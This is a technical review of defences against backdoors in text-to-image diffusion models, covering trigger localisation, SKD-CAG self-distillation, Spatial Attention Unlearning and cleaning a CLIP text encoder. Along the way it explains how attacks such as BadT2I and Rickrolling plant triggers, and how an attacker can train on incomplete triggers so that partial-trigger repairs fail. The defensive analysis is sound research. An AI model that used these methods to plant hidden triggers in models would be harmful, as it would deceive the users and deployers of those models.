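| Form of trigger | Attack | T2IShield | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | BadT2I | 86.8 | 96.8 | 98.8 |
| Several tokens ("cool car") | MasqLoRA | 81.3 | 96.8 | 98.5 |
| Special character | Rickrolling | 89.2 | 93.3 | 96.0 |
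| Sentence ("I like this photo.") | BadT2I | 73.8 | 81.5 | 89.2 |

The T2IShield figures for longer triggers are puzzling because its published search is set to one token and cannot return a whole phrase or sentence. Li and colleagues must have adapted the search, but their paper does not explain how. They also report much higher detection accuracy for T2IShield than *Backdoor Sentinel* does, about 85% on both BadT2I and EvilEdit against roughly 50%. The three methods ranked in the same order for every form of trigger, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

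Sentences were the hardest triggers for all three methods. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, NDDL fully recovered 84.3% of sentence triggers and NaviT2I 80.7%. Both also did worse on models that use a transformer instead of a U-Net. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, NDDL recovered 87.5% of triggers from the Rickrolling attack and NaviT2I 75.5%.

Finding only part of a trigger can still be useful, because the removal method of Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues does not need the whole trigger. IBA is a more basic problem because its trigger is the order of the words, as in "The child at table drew on big paper", and none of those words is suspicious in itself. Even a perfect localisation method would have no token to report, so the defender would need a repair method that can start from the whole flagged prompt.

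## Training the model to treat triggered prompts as clean ones

A defender who has found the trigger also needs to know what the model should generate instead of the backdoor's output. The backdoored model can provide this target itself, because it still generates normal images from clean prompts. In August 2025, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues introduced Self-Knowledge Distillation with Cross-Attention Guidance (SKD-CAG), which trains the model to respond to a prompt containing the trigger as it already responds to the same prompt without it.

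Knowledge distillation is an older technique in which a small network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger trained network, the teacher. In SKD-CAG, both roles go to the backdoored model. It acts as the teacher when it receives the clean prompt $s$ and as the student when it receives the triggered prompt $s \oplus \rho$. Training aims at

$$\mathcal{L}\big( f_{\theta'}(s \oplus \rho),\; f_{\theta'}(s) \big) \approx 0$$

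where $f_{\theta'}$ is the backdoored model and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between two outputs.

The method assumes that the trigger adds nothing to the meaning of the prompt. This holds for an invisible character or a stray phrase, but less well for EvilEdit's trigger "beautiful cat". If a defender used "cat" as the clean prompt, the model would draw cats again but would also learn to ignore "beautiful" in front of "cat". If the trigger is the word "dog" itself, deleting it leaves no prompt that asks for a dog, so the method has no clean prompt to use as the teacher.

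### One round of training

Each round compares two runs of the U-Net.

1. The defender takes a noisy latent $z_t$ at some step $t$. The usual way to get one is to encode a captioned picture and add noise to it.
2. The teacher receives $z_t$, $t$ and the clean caption. The defender records its predicted noise and its cross-attention maps.
3. The student receives the same $z_t$ and $t$, with the trigger added to the caption. The latent has to be the same, or the two predictions would differ for reasons unrelated to the trigger.
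4. The defender computes the loss and adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce it.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues train only the U-Net, because BadT2I, the attack they defend against, plants its backdoor there. This choice limits the method. After a Rickrolling attack, the U-Net receives almost the same text features for a triggered boat prompt as for a genuine request for Rick Astley, so it has little basis for distinguishing them. Training it to draw a boat for the triggered prompt would probably damage its ability to draw Astley on request.

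The procedure closely resembles the attack it reverses. To plant a style backdoor, Zhai and colleagues also trained the U-Net's response to triggered prompts to match a teacher's predictions. Their teacher was a frozen clean U-Net that received the prompt with a style description added, such as "black and white photo". SKD-CAG gives its teacher the clean prompt instead. A second loss term in the attack keeps the model's predictions on clean prompts close to those of the frozen U-Net. SKD-CAG's published loss has no such term. The method relies instead on each triggered caption containing the whole clean caption, so the student keeps training on ordinary scenes while it unlearns the trigger.

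### Two details the paper leaves open

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues do not specify whether the teacher's weights stay fixed while the student's change. Wang and colleagues' summary of the method in *Backdoor Sentinel* describes the two roles in the same terms and does not specify this either.

A frozen copy of the backdoored model, used as the teacher, gives the same output for a clean prompt throughout training. If the teacher and student instead share one changing set of weights, every update made for triggered prompts also shifts the teacher's outputs slightly, and any damage becomes part of the next target. Worse, if training adjusts the weights through both the clean and triggered runs, the loss would also fall when the clean output moved towards the triggered one, which could put the attacker's patch into ordinary pictures.

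A defender who implements the method would do better to freeze a copy of the U-Net as the teacher, though this means holding a second U-Net in memory. Adding the missing loss term for clean prompts would then only require running the student on the clean caption, since the teacher's prediction for that caption has already been computed.

The other open detail is how to pair the tokens. A trigger at the front of a prompt shifts every word after it, as this example with a two-token trigger shows.

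| Position | Teacher's prompt | Student's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | new |
| 2 | castle | trigger |
| 3 | on | a |
| 4 | a | castle |
| 5 | hill | on |
| 6 | end marker | a |
| 7 | padding | hill |

It makes sense to pair the maps by word, so that the student's map for "castle" at position 4 is compared with the teacher's map for "castle" at position 2. Pairing them by position would require the student's map for "castle" to match the teacher's map for the second "a". The published formula numbers the tokens from 1 to $N$ without addressing this shift. It also uses one map per token, without specifying how to combine the maps from a U-Net's many cross-attention layers.

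### The noise loss

The first part of the loss is the mean squared difference between the teacher's and the student's predicted noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{pred} = \frac{1}{W H C} \sum_{i=1}^{W} \sum_{j=1}^{H} \sum_{k=1}^{C} \big( P^{T}_{ijk} - P^{S}_{ijk} \big)^2$$

Here $P^{T}$ and $P^{S}$ are the teacher's and student's predictions, each with width $W$, height $H$ and $C$ channels. Suppose a prediction has only four numbers. The teacher predicts $(0.2, -0.1, 0.4, 0)$ and the student predicts $(0.2, -0.1, 0.9, 0)$. They differ by 0.5 in one place, so the loss is $0.5^2 / 4 = 0.0625$.

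Matching the predicted noise is enough in principle, because if the student's prediction matched the teacher's exactly at every step, the triggered prompt would give the same picture as the clean prompt from the same starting noise.

In practice some difference remains, and guidance enlarges it. Let $c$ and $c_{tr}$ be the text features of the clean and the triggered prompt. When the guidance formula combines each of them with the empty prompt, the parts that depend only on the empty prompt cancel out:

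$$\tilde{\epsilon}(c_{tr}) - \tilde{\epsilon}(c) = s \cdot \big( \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{tr}) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \big)$$

A guidance scale $s$ of 7.5, a common setting, multiplies the squared difference by about 56, so a mean squared difference of 0.001 after training would become about 0.056 during generation. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, and the defender has to generate images to check.

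### The attention loss

The second part compares the cross-attention maps, token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{attn} = \frac{1}{N W H} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{i=1}^{W} \sum_{j=1}^{H} \big( M^{T}_{n}(i,j) - M^{S}_{n}(i,j) \big)^2$$

$M^{T}_{n}$ and $M^{S}_{n}$ are the maps of token $n$ in the teacher and the student, $N$ is the number of tokens, and $W$ and $H$ are now the width and height of a map. A weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two parts:

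$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{pred} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{attn}$$

The attention loss trains the ordinary words' maps back to their normal shapes, which counteracts the assimilation that Wang and colleagues use in T2IShield. BadT2I causes little assimilation, so against that attack the loss probably acts mostly on the trigger's own map.

That map has no counterpart in the teacher, because the clean prompt does not contain the trigger. The defender has to invent a target for it. Suppose that the target is zero everywhere, that the prompt has two tokens, and that each map is a grid of two by two. The ordinary token's maps match. The trigger's map in the student is $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0)$, so its squared differences from zero add up to $0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66$. Dividing by the eight values in the two maps gives 0.0825. With the noise loss from the earlier example and $\alpha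 = 0.5$, the total is

$$0.5 \times 0.0625 + 0.5 \times 0.0825 = 0.0725$$

The example ignores the rule that the attention weights at each image location add up to 1. If the prompt had only two tokens, the ordinary token would have a weight of 1 everywhere in the teacher but $(0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 1)$ in the student. Its map would contribute another 0.66, doubling the attention loss to 0.165. Because of the same rule, the weight that training removes from the trigger's map during the repair goes to the remaining tokens, and the comparison with the teacher determines which of them should get it.

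Real attention weights are also much smaller than those in the example. Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 tokens, so the average weight is 1/77, or about 0.013, and the squared differences are tiny. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 weights the two losses equally but does not give them equal influence on training.

### What to put in place of the trigger's map

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried three targets for the missing map.

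The black image is the zero target from the example. If the trigger's attention weight is zero at some location, its value vector contributes nothing to that layer's output there, whatever the attacker has stored in it. The student can in principle match every map at once, because the teacher's maps for the ordinary tokens already add up to 1 at each location and the trigger's map adds zero. The trigger can still affect the U-Net indirectly, since the text features of the words after it carry some trace of it.

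Gaussian noise is meant to scatter the trigger's attention over the whole picture, so that it no longer settles on the region where the attacker's content appears. The paper gives neither the mean of the noise nor its spread, and it does not specify whether the training draws new noise each time. These details matter more than they might seem to. If the training redraws a target $G$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every round, the expected squared error for an attention weight $M$ is

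$$\mathbb{E}\big[(M - G)^2\big] = (M - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

which is lowest when $M = \mu$. The trigger would then learn a flat map at height $\mu$. With a mean of zero this is the black image again, approached by a noisier path. With a positive mean, the trigger keeps a small share of attention everywhere. The targets then add up to more than 1, so the student can only settle on a compromise between them.

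For the third target, the defender puts random real words into the clean prompt in the trigger's place and trains the trigger's map to match theirs. This worked by far the worst of the three, although in theory it is the neatest. The teacher's prompt has the same number of words as the student's, and all the target maps can come from a single run, in which they add up to 1.

### Results on patches and styles

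Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues experimented on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with BadT2I's patch and black-and-white backdoors. They trained each version of their method for 75 epochs (passes through the training data) with $\alpha$ at 0.5, then tested it on 100 triggered prompts. The version without attention guidance, SKD, uses only the noise loss.

| Version | Patch: removal accuracy | Patch: CLIP-IQA | Style: removal accuracy | Style: CLIP-IQA |
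|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | Not reported | 0.6496 | Not reported | 0.7016 |
| SKD (no attention loss) | 97% | 0.6932 | 90% | 0.7046 |
| SKD-CAG, Gaussian noise | 100% | 0.6891 | 85% | 0.7135 |
| SKD-CAG, black image | 98% | 0.7071 | 93% | 0.7162 |
| SKD-CAG, random words | 45% | 0.6677 | 76% | 0.7117 |

The noise loss alone removed 97% of patches, as many as fine-tuning on the original pictures did, and 90% of styles. Adding attention guidance, with the best target for each backdoor, raised both figures by three percentage points, or three pictures in a test of 100.

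A bad attention target does more harm than leaving out the attention loss. With random words as the target, removal accuracy on patches fell from 97% to 45%, even though the noise loss still made up half of the formula. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues report that redirecting attention in this way was ineffective but do not explain why. One likely reason is that a real word's attention map is high somewhere in the picture, so a trigger that learns to copy it keeps substantial attention there and its value vector still affects the image. The two losses may also conflict if the predicted noise comes from the clean prompt and the maps come from a prompt with extra words, because the student then has to imitate the teacher's responses to two different prompts.

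Gaussian noise worked slightly better than the black image on patches (100% against 98%) but clearly worse on style (85% against 93%), where it also did worse than SKD with no attention loss. The attention maps that Zhai and colleagues published for BadT2I suggest an explanation. In their example of a patch backdoor, the trigger's attention concentrates on the corner where the patch appears, so scattering it weakens the trigger there. In their style example, the attention already covers the whole picture, so noise changes little, whereas the black image reduces the attention everywhere. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues explain their style results in much the same way, saying that minimising the trigger's attention works better than disrupting its location.

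A defender often does not know which kind of content the attacker chose, or has found more than one kind. The black image is the safer choice in that case because it came within two pictures of the best result on patches, had the best result on style, and had the highest image quality on both.

All versions except the one with random words removed patches better than style. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues attribute the difference to style being spread diffusely over the image. The size of the loss cannot explain it, because patches gave the weaker signal. In BadT2I's original tests, the patch covered a 128 by 128 pixel corner of a 512 by 512 image, or one sixteenth of the area. An error of 0.5 confined to that corner adds only about $0.25/16 \approx 0.016$ to the noise loss, whereas the same error across the whole image adds 0.25.

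The style percentages are also hard to interpret because Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues report no removal accuracy for the model before the repair. When Zhai and colleagues tested their attack with an automatic classifier, the black-and-white backdoor worked on only 75.7% of triggered prompts, while patches appeared on 88.5% to 98.8%, depending on the patch. An unrepaired model with the style backdoor might therefore pass as clean on about a quarter of triggered prompts. If the backdoor that Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues removed was about as reliable as the original, a score of 93% means attack success fell from roughly 76% to 7%, and the 76% score for random words means it fell to 24%.

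Every version had a higher CLIP-IQA score than the backdoored model on both backdoors, which rules out severe damage. Part of the rise on patches may come from the removal of the patch itself, if it made the pictures look worse. The scores do not support the main claim for attention guidance, that it preserves the rest of the picture. On patches, SKD, which has no guidance, scored slightly higher (0.6932) than the guided version with Gaussian noise (0.6891). The evidence for the claim is a set of sample pictures in which SKD removes the patch but draws a noticeably different scene from the one the model drew before the attack, while SKD-CAG stays close to the original. The benefit is plausible because the attention maps determine where things appear in a picture. The defender could measure it by comparing each repaired picture with the one the backdoored model draws from the same starting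 noise and the clean prompt.

BadT2I can also replace one object with another, but Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues did not test this. The premise of the method should still hold, since the trigger is separate from the word "dog" and the teacher still draws a dog. Zhai and colleagues found that in their dog-to-cat example, the trigger's attention falls on features that distinguish a cat, such as the nose, whiskers and ears, so the region that matters is small and moves with the animal. It is unclear whether noise or a black image would work better for such a region. Wang and colleagues tested replaced objects in *Backdoor Sentinel*, but their main comparison of repair methods does not include SKD-CAG.

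### How much weight attention should get

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues repeated the repair with four values of $\alpha$ to choose one. The row for zero comes from the main experiment, because SKD is SKD-CAG with $\alpha$ set to 0.

| $\alpha$ | Share of the loss from attention | Removal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 97% |
| 0.3 | Less than half | 97% |
| 0.5 | Half | 100% |
| 0.7 | More than half | 90% |
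| 1 | All | 0% |

The test for the four higher values used 50 prompts. Since 97% of 50 is 48.5, either some prompts produced more than one picture or the percentage is approximate. The differences between 0, 0.3 and 0.5 come to one or two pictures, so the table is better evidence against high values than for 0.5 in particular.

The zero at the bottom is the most informative result, because it shows that a model trained only to match attention maps still produced the attacker's content on every prompt. This was probably the version with Gaussian noise on the patch backdoor, since it reached 100% at 0.5, as that version did in the main experiment. A scattered map can leave the trigger some attention in the top-left corner, and the loss does not directly change what the trigger contributes there. The patch could also come from the words after the trigger, whose maps may look normal even when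 their contents are abnormal.

Attention matching therefore supplements noise matching and cannot replace it. The result also suggests that attention maps are an unreliable way to judge a repair, since a trigger with a harmless-looking map may still work.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also tried giving the attention loss more weight early in generation, when the picture is still mostly noise. They argue that the early steps determine the structure of the picture, while the late steps, with low $t$, add only fine detail. The weighted version is

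$$\mathcal{L}_{attn\_wt} = \mathcal{L}_{attn} \cdot \frac{t}{T}$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps. With 1,000 steps, the attention loss at step 900 counts nine times as much as at step 100. The sample pictures looked slightly better than without the weighting, but traces of the backdoor remained. The paper gives no percentages for this test.

The weighting makes sense for this attack, because Wang and colleagues found that BadT2I's disturbances cluster so early that they could limit their own repair to the first fifth of denoising. But if training picks steps evenly, the factor $t/T$ averages one half, so the weighting also halves the attention loss overall. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the noise loss then has a weight of 0.5 and the attention loss an average weight of 0.25, the same ratio as an unweighted loss with $\alpha$ at one third. The experiment therefore changed both the timing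 and the amount of attention guidance, and it is unclear which change let the backdoor survive. A fairer test would use $2t/T$, which averages 1.

### When the defender knows only part of the trigger

The full trigger in the experiments by Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues was "New Trigger". To test whether knowing part of it was enough, they repeated the Gaussian-noise version of the repair on the patch backdoor as if they knew only one of the two words.

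| Words used in the repair | Removal accuracy | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|
| "New Trigger" | 100% | 0.6891 |
| "New" | 99% | 0.7045 |
| "Trigger" | 95% | 0.6961 |

They conclude that the method remains very effective in all practical scenarios. That conclusion rests on only one phrase and one kind of backdoor, and there is a particular reason to doubt that the result would hold against a careful attacker.

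Zhai and colleagues tested a trigger made of common words, "I love diffusion". After simple poisoning, prompts that contained only some of these words also produced the patch. This is a flaw for an attacker because it makes the backdoor easier to notice. It also helps a defender. If "New" alone activates the patch, the student's prediction for that word differs from the teacher's, and the noise loss can correct the difference.

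Zhai and colleagues then corrected the flaw by including incomplete and misplaced triggers among the clean examples during poisoning, so that the patch appeared only when the whole phrase came at the start of the prompt. Suppose a defender tries to repair such a model knowing only "New". Given "New" and a caption, the student draws a clean picture, as the teacher does. Their predictions nearly agree, so the noise loss is close to zero from the start and the training has almost nothing to remove. The attention loss would still act on the map for "New", but attention matching alone removed nothing in the test of $\alpha$.

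Whether a fragment of the trigger is enough therefore depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues do not report whether "New" or "Trigger" alone produced the patch before the repair. A defender can test a fragment by generating a few dozen pictures with it in front of ordinary captions. If any show the attacker's content, SKD-CAG has a signal it can use. If none do, the defender should look for the rest of the trigger before applying SKD-CAG, and try the fragment both at the start of the prompt and where it was found.

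Research on other kinds of model gives mixed evidence on whether a repair for one trigger will extend to others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, a 2026 paper on language models, studies how unlearning different backdoors is related, as a possible way to remove triggers that nobody has identified. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses a search procedure on image classifiers to find alternative triggers, which are inputs other than the attacker's that activate the same backdoor. Fine-tuning the classifier to label pictures with these triggers correctly mostly failed. For three attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, attack success stayed above 95% afterwards. The paper's explanation is that many inputs can activate the backdoor, so suppressing one leaves the others working. This result does not contradict the 95% and 99% for "New Trigger", because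 an alternative trigger found by search differs from a word taken out of a phrase, and a classifier differs from an image generator. Still, a defender who has repaired a model with a fragment should test it with the full phrase once that becomes known.

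## Correcting the image regions that the trigger affects

BadT2I's patch backdoor changes only one corner of the picture, so a defender might try to correct just that corner. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, April 2025) proposed a method of this kind four months before the same five researchers published SKD-CAG. Spatial Attention Unlearning (SAU) compares latents from clean and triggered prompts to find the regions that the trigger changed, then blends those regions towards the clean version. The defender needs the model's weights and the trigger, but not the original training data or a clean copy of the model.

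### Finding the affected regions

The defender generates $N$ images from clean prompts and $N$ from triggered ones, records their latents $h_c$ and $h_{tr}$, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{tr,i} - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{c,i}$$

The result, $\Delta$, is the trigger's signature. Averaging helps because the scenes vary between images and largely cancel out, while the patch always appears in the same place. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the latent of a 512 by 512 image is a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each location, so BadT2I's patch occupies a 16 by 16 block in the top-left corner.

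The activation map $A = \|\Delta\|_2$ is the length of the signature at each location, so it is highest where the trigger changes the latent most.

SAU then looks for the signature in a newly generated image by computing a cosine similarity map. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, from 1 (the same) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). The published formula compares the new latent $h$ with $A$, which can't work location by location because $h$ has four numbers at each location and $A$ has only one. Jha and colleagues describe the activation map as also containing the latent values associated with the trigger, so they probably compare $h$ with $\Delta$:

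$$S = \frac{h \cdot \Delta}{\|h\|\,\|\Delta\|}$$

This measure ignores how large the trigger's effect is. The following example uses two numbers per location instead of four.

| Location | Signature $\Delta$ | Activation $A$ | New latent $h$ | Similarity $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the patch | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 | (1.2, −0.5) | 0.97 |
| Elsewhere | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | (0.5, 1.2) | 0.97 |

The second location's signature is tiny and may only be leftover variation between scenes, but it scores as high as the patch. With four numbers per location, two random directions have a similarity above 0.9 about 2% of the time, which would wrongly select about 70 of the 3,840 locations outside the patch. A defender could avoid most of these errors by ignoring locations where $A$ is small.

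### From the similarity map to two masks

SAU turns the similarity map $S$ into two masks, which are grids of ones and zeros. The primary mask $m_p$ is 1 wherever $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau_1$, and marks the regions that need a strong correction. To make the secondary mask $m_s$, SAU blurs $S$ by replacing each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, then applies a second threshold, $\tau_2$. This mask is meant to catch weaker changes around the edges of the patch.

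Each mask then passes through a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde{m} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (m - 0.5)}}$$

Jha and colleagues include this step to make the transition between corrected and uncorrected regions gradual, but it can't, because the mask contains only ones and zeros and the sigmoid therefore has only two possible outputs. With $\beta = 10$, every 1 becomes 0.993 and every 0 becomes 0.007, so the edge is almost as abrupt as before. Applying the sigmoid to the similarity map itself, before thresholding, would give a gradual edge.

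### Blending in the clean latent

The corrected latent combines the triggered latent with the clean one:

$$h_{final} = h_{tr}\,(1 - \tilde{m}_p)(1 - \tilde{m}_s) + \alpha\, h_c\, \tilde{m}_p + 0.5\,\alpha\, h_c\, \tilde{m}_s$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction and is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in SKD-CAG's loss. We can see what the formula does by treating the smoothed masks as exactly 0 or 1.

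Suppose that at a location inside both masks, the clean latent has the value 0.6 and the triggered latent −1.2. The first term is zero, so the triggered value has no effect. The other two terms add up to $1.5\,\alpha \times 0.6$. With $\alpha = 2/3$, this is 0.6, the correct clean value. With $\alpha = 1$, which might seem natural for a full replacement, it is 0.9, or 50% too high.

Outside both masks, the last two terms are zero and the first has a weight of 1, so the triggered latent is unchanged for any value of $\alpha$.

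Locations inside only one mask are more of a problem.

| Location | Weight of triggered latent | Weight of clean latent | Total if $\alpha = 2/3$ | $\alpha$ needed for a total of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside both masks | 1 | 0 | 1 | Any |
| Primary mask only | 0 | $\alpha$ | 0.67 | 1 |
| Secondary mask only | 0 | $0.5\,\alpha$ | 0.33 | 2 |
| Both masks | 0 | $1.5\,\alpha$ | 1 | 2/3 |

No single $\alpha$ suits every case. The secondary mask alone would typically cover a ring around the patch. Jha and colleagues describe a gentle correction there, mixing some of the clean latent into the triggered one. But their formula removes the triggered latent completely and, with $\alpha$ at 2/3, replaces it with a third of the clean one. This would probably leave a visible ring in the picture.

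An ordinary weighted average would do what they describe:

$$h_{final} = (1 - w)\, h_{tr} + w\, h_c, \qquad w = \alpha \cdot \max(\tilde{m}_p,\; 0.5\,\tilde{m}_s)$$

The weights now always add up to 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the primary region takes the clean latent and the surrounding ring takes half of each. Jha and colleagues may have used something like this in their code, since their sample images look reasonable, but they published no values for $\alpha$, $\beta$, the thresholds or the blur widths.

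As a last step, SAU applies a Gaussian blur to the whole latent to hide any remaining seams. This conflicts with the aim of leaving unaffected regions unchanged, because each latent location corresponds to 8 by 8 pixels, so even a narrow blur removes fine detail everywhere. Blurring only along the mask edges would do less damage.

### Results on the patch backdoor

Jha and colleagues tested SAU on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with BadT2I's patch and black-and-white backdoors. They report that SAU removed the patch from every one of the more than 100 images they tested. The CLIP-IQA score rose from 0.6496 before the correction to 0.7023 after.

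The abstract calls the second figure, a CLIP-IQA result, a "CLIP score" and mentions it together with the claim that the images match their prompts. "CLIP score" usually means a different measure, which compares an image with its prompt. CLIP-IQA does not compare them, so the result is not evidence that SAU preserves what the user asked for.

The 100% removal accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems. BadT2I's patch always appears in the same corner, so a defender could get the same result by masking that corner, without computing a signature or a similarity map. A patch that appeared in a different place each time would have been a better test of whether SAU can locate the damage. It would also have been much harder for SAU, because averaging many images would spread the signature thinly over the whole grid.

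### Why a change of style defeats the method

The 100% figure in the abstract applies only to the patch backdoor, although the abstract mentions both kinds just before it. For the black-and-white backdoor, Jha and colleagues report partial mitigation and show sample pictures, but give no removal accuracy. They attribute the partial result to the style affecting the whole image, which leaves the map no particular region to highlight.

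The thresholds make this worse. If the trigger changes every location to a similar degree, a high threshold selects a few scattered spots and leaves the rest of the picture black and white. A low threshold selects everything, so the blending step replaces the entire triggered latent with the clean one. That would restore the colours but make the masks unnecessary.

The signature may also miss changes that the trigger makes, because it averages them across pictures and opposite changes cancel. Suppose one of the numbers at each location represented colour, with positive values for red and negative values for blue. One clean picture has a red barn at some location (+0.8) and another has a blue lake there (−0.8). The trigger turns both grey (0). The changes, −0.8 and +0.8, average to zero, so the signature is empty at that location even though the trigger altered both pictures. Real latents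 do not encode colour so neatly, but the same cancellation can happen whenever the change depends on the scene.

Object replacement should cause similar trouble, since a cat that replaces a dog can appear anywhere in the frame and in any pose. Jha and colleagues did not test object replacement and left content-based backdoors to future work.

### Whether SAU is unlearning at all

Unlearning has to change the model, but SAU's published steps only perform calculations on latents, with no loss function or training. Jha and colleagues report training the two comparison methods for 400 and 200 epochs but give no figure for SAU. In their introduction, they say SAU adjusts attention weights, which are values that the U-Net computes afresh for each image, but no step in the detailed description adjusts them. The "attention" in the name seems to refer to the activation map.

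SAU may still update the model's weights. Jha and colleagues present it as a way to remove backdoors from a model, and they could have used the blended latents as training targets without describing that stage. *Backdoor Sentinel*, by Wang and colleagues, also classes both SAU and SKD-CAG as unlearning methods. However, its summary of SAU, in a review of earlier work, is brief and mentions no weight update, and Wang and colleagues did not test SAU.

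On the available evidence, SAU most likely edits latents while the model generates a picture and leaves the weights unchanged. A defender with an implementation could check this by comparing the model's weights before and after running it, but the SAU paper doesn't link to any code. As of February 2026, Jha and colleagues had posted only the original version of the paper, dated 21 April 2025. The same researchers did release code with their SKD-CAG paper. That paper neither cites SAU nor includes it in its comparison, although the backdoored models in the two papers have the same CLIP-IQA score before repair.

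If this reading is right, the backdoor is still in the model. A company could run SAU as a filter on its own service, but anyone who received the weights without the filter would get a working backdoor.

The filter would also have to act at the right time. In their work on NDDL, Li and colleagues derive a limit on how far a triggered run can drift from a clean one. If $e_t$ is the gap between the two runs at step $t$, measured on their compact summaries of each step, then

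$$\|e_{t+1}\| \le L_t \|e_t\| + \|\delta_t\|$$

where $\delta_t$ is the new disturbance that the trigger adds at that step and $L_t$ limits how much the model can magnify an existing gap. An edit that restored the clean state completely would set $e_t$ to zero but would not affect $\delta_t$, because the weights and the prompt are unchanged. The trigger could therefore disturb the very next step. SAU would have to correct the latent repeatedly, or wait until the last step and correct it once. Jha and colleagues record latents at every step but do not specify when they apply the correction.

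A more basic objection is that obtaining the clean latent may make the blending unnecessary. The blending formula needs a clean latent of the same scene, because the average of many clean images would put a meaningless blur in the corner of the castle picture. The obvious way to get this latent is to run the model on the same prompt without the trigger, from the same starting noise. But the decoder can turn that latent directly into a clean picture, which is what SAU is supposed to produce.

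Even a perfect correction would not improve on the clean latent $h_c$. Suppose the masks cover exactly the region that the trigger changed, and the weights add up to 1. Then $h_{final}$ equals $h_c$ inside the masks. The trigger had no effect outside them, so $h_{tr}$ equals $h_c$ there too. The corrected latent is therefore the same as the clean latent everywhere, and the final blur can only make it worse.

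Deleting the trigger from the prompt gives the same picture with one run of the model instead of two and no thresholds to set. It also works against the black-and-white backdoor, on which SAU performs poorly. Like SAU, deletion leaves the backdoor in the weights, but it is not presented as a repair. Deletion, like the SKD-CAG method of Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, is less suitable for a meaningful trigger such as "beautiful cat". SAU has the same difficulty because it needs a clean prompt to produce the clean latent.

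The masks could be more useful as part of a training method. A defender could multiply SKD-CAG's noise loss by the mask at each location, so that training focused more on the patch than on the rest of the picture. Because this would change the model's weights, the clean run would be needed only as a teacher during the repair, not for every triggered prompt afterwards. Neither paper tests this combination.

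## Erasing the trigger from the text features

A defender who corrects latents must repeat the correction for every picture. The defender can instead repair the text encoder, which turns the prompt into text features before denoising begins. If the repaired encoder produces the same features with and without the trigger, the U-Net receives the same input for both prompts and generates the same picture.

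### How Rickrolling trains the encoder

To plant a backdoor in the CLIP text encoder, Struppek and colleagues start with two copies of the clean encoder. The teacher $E$ keeps its weights, while training changes the student $\tilde{E}$ to reduce two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{backdoor} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{v \in X} d\big( E(y_t),\, \tilde{E}(v \oplus t) \big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{utility} = \frac{1}{|X'|} \sum_{w \in X'} d\big( E(w),\, \tilde{E}(w) \big)$$

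$X$ and $X'$ are batches of ordinary captions, $v \oplus t$ is a caption containing the trigger $t$, and $y_t$ is the description that the attacker wants the model to follow. The function $d$ measures the distance between two sets of features. The backdoor loss moves the features of triggered captions towards those of the attacker's description, and the utility loss keeps the features of clean captions where they were. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{utility} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{backdoor}$, where $\beta$ weights the backdoor loss against the utility loss.

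Struppek and colleagues also used this objective to remove unwanted concepts from an encoder. They treated words associated with nudity as triggers and trained the student to encode each prompt as if the word were missing. The model then stopped generating nudity for those words, although a prompt about taking a shower could still produce it. Missing such indirect prompts matters less when removing a backdoor, because a trigger is usually one fixed character or phrase, while a concept can be expressed in many ways.

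Other researchers have used the same kind of training for protection. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, made CLIP forget people's names by fine-tuning it for a few minutes to encode each name as a neutral term such as "a person". They added a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values, which reduced the damage to the encoder's other abilities. *Buster* (2024) describes an encoder that redirects unsafe prompts to a harmless target, such as a picture of a cat.

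### Turning the objective around

To clean an encoder, a defender can replace the attacker's description with the clean version of the same caption:

$$\mathcal{L}_{clean} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{v \in X} d\big( E_T(v),\, E_S(v \oplus t) \big)$$

The student $E_S$ starts with the backdoored weights, and the utility loss is unchanged. The teacher $E_T$ can be a clean copy of the encoder. A defender without one can use a frozen copy of the backdoored encoder, which still gives nearly normal features for clean prompts.

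This applies SKD-CAG's aim to text features instead of predicted noise. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues trained only the U-Net, so their results don't show how well the encoder version works, and Struppek and colleagues left defences to future work. The closest evidence is the name-removal experiment by Hintersdorf and colleagues. A loss of the same form broke an association that CLIP had learned from a huge number of pictures, and a planted backdoor should be no harder to break.

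The method would take little compute because it needs only captions, not images or denoising. Struppek and colleagues needed about 100 seconds on one graphics card for 100 steps of training, and cleaning involves the same calculations. If the trigger is a homoglyph, the defender can also recover the exact clean caption by putting the Latin letter back.

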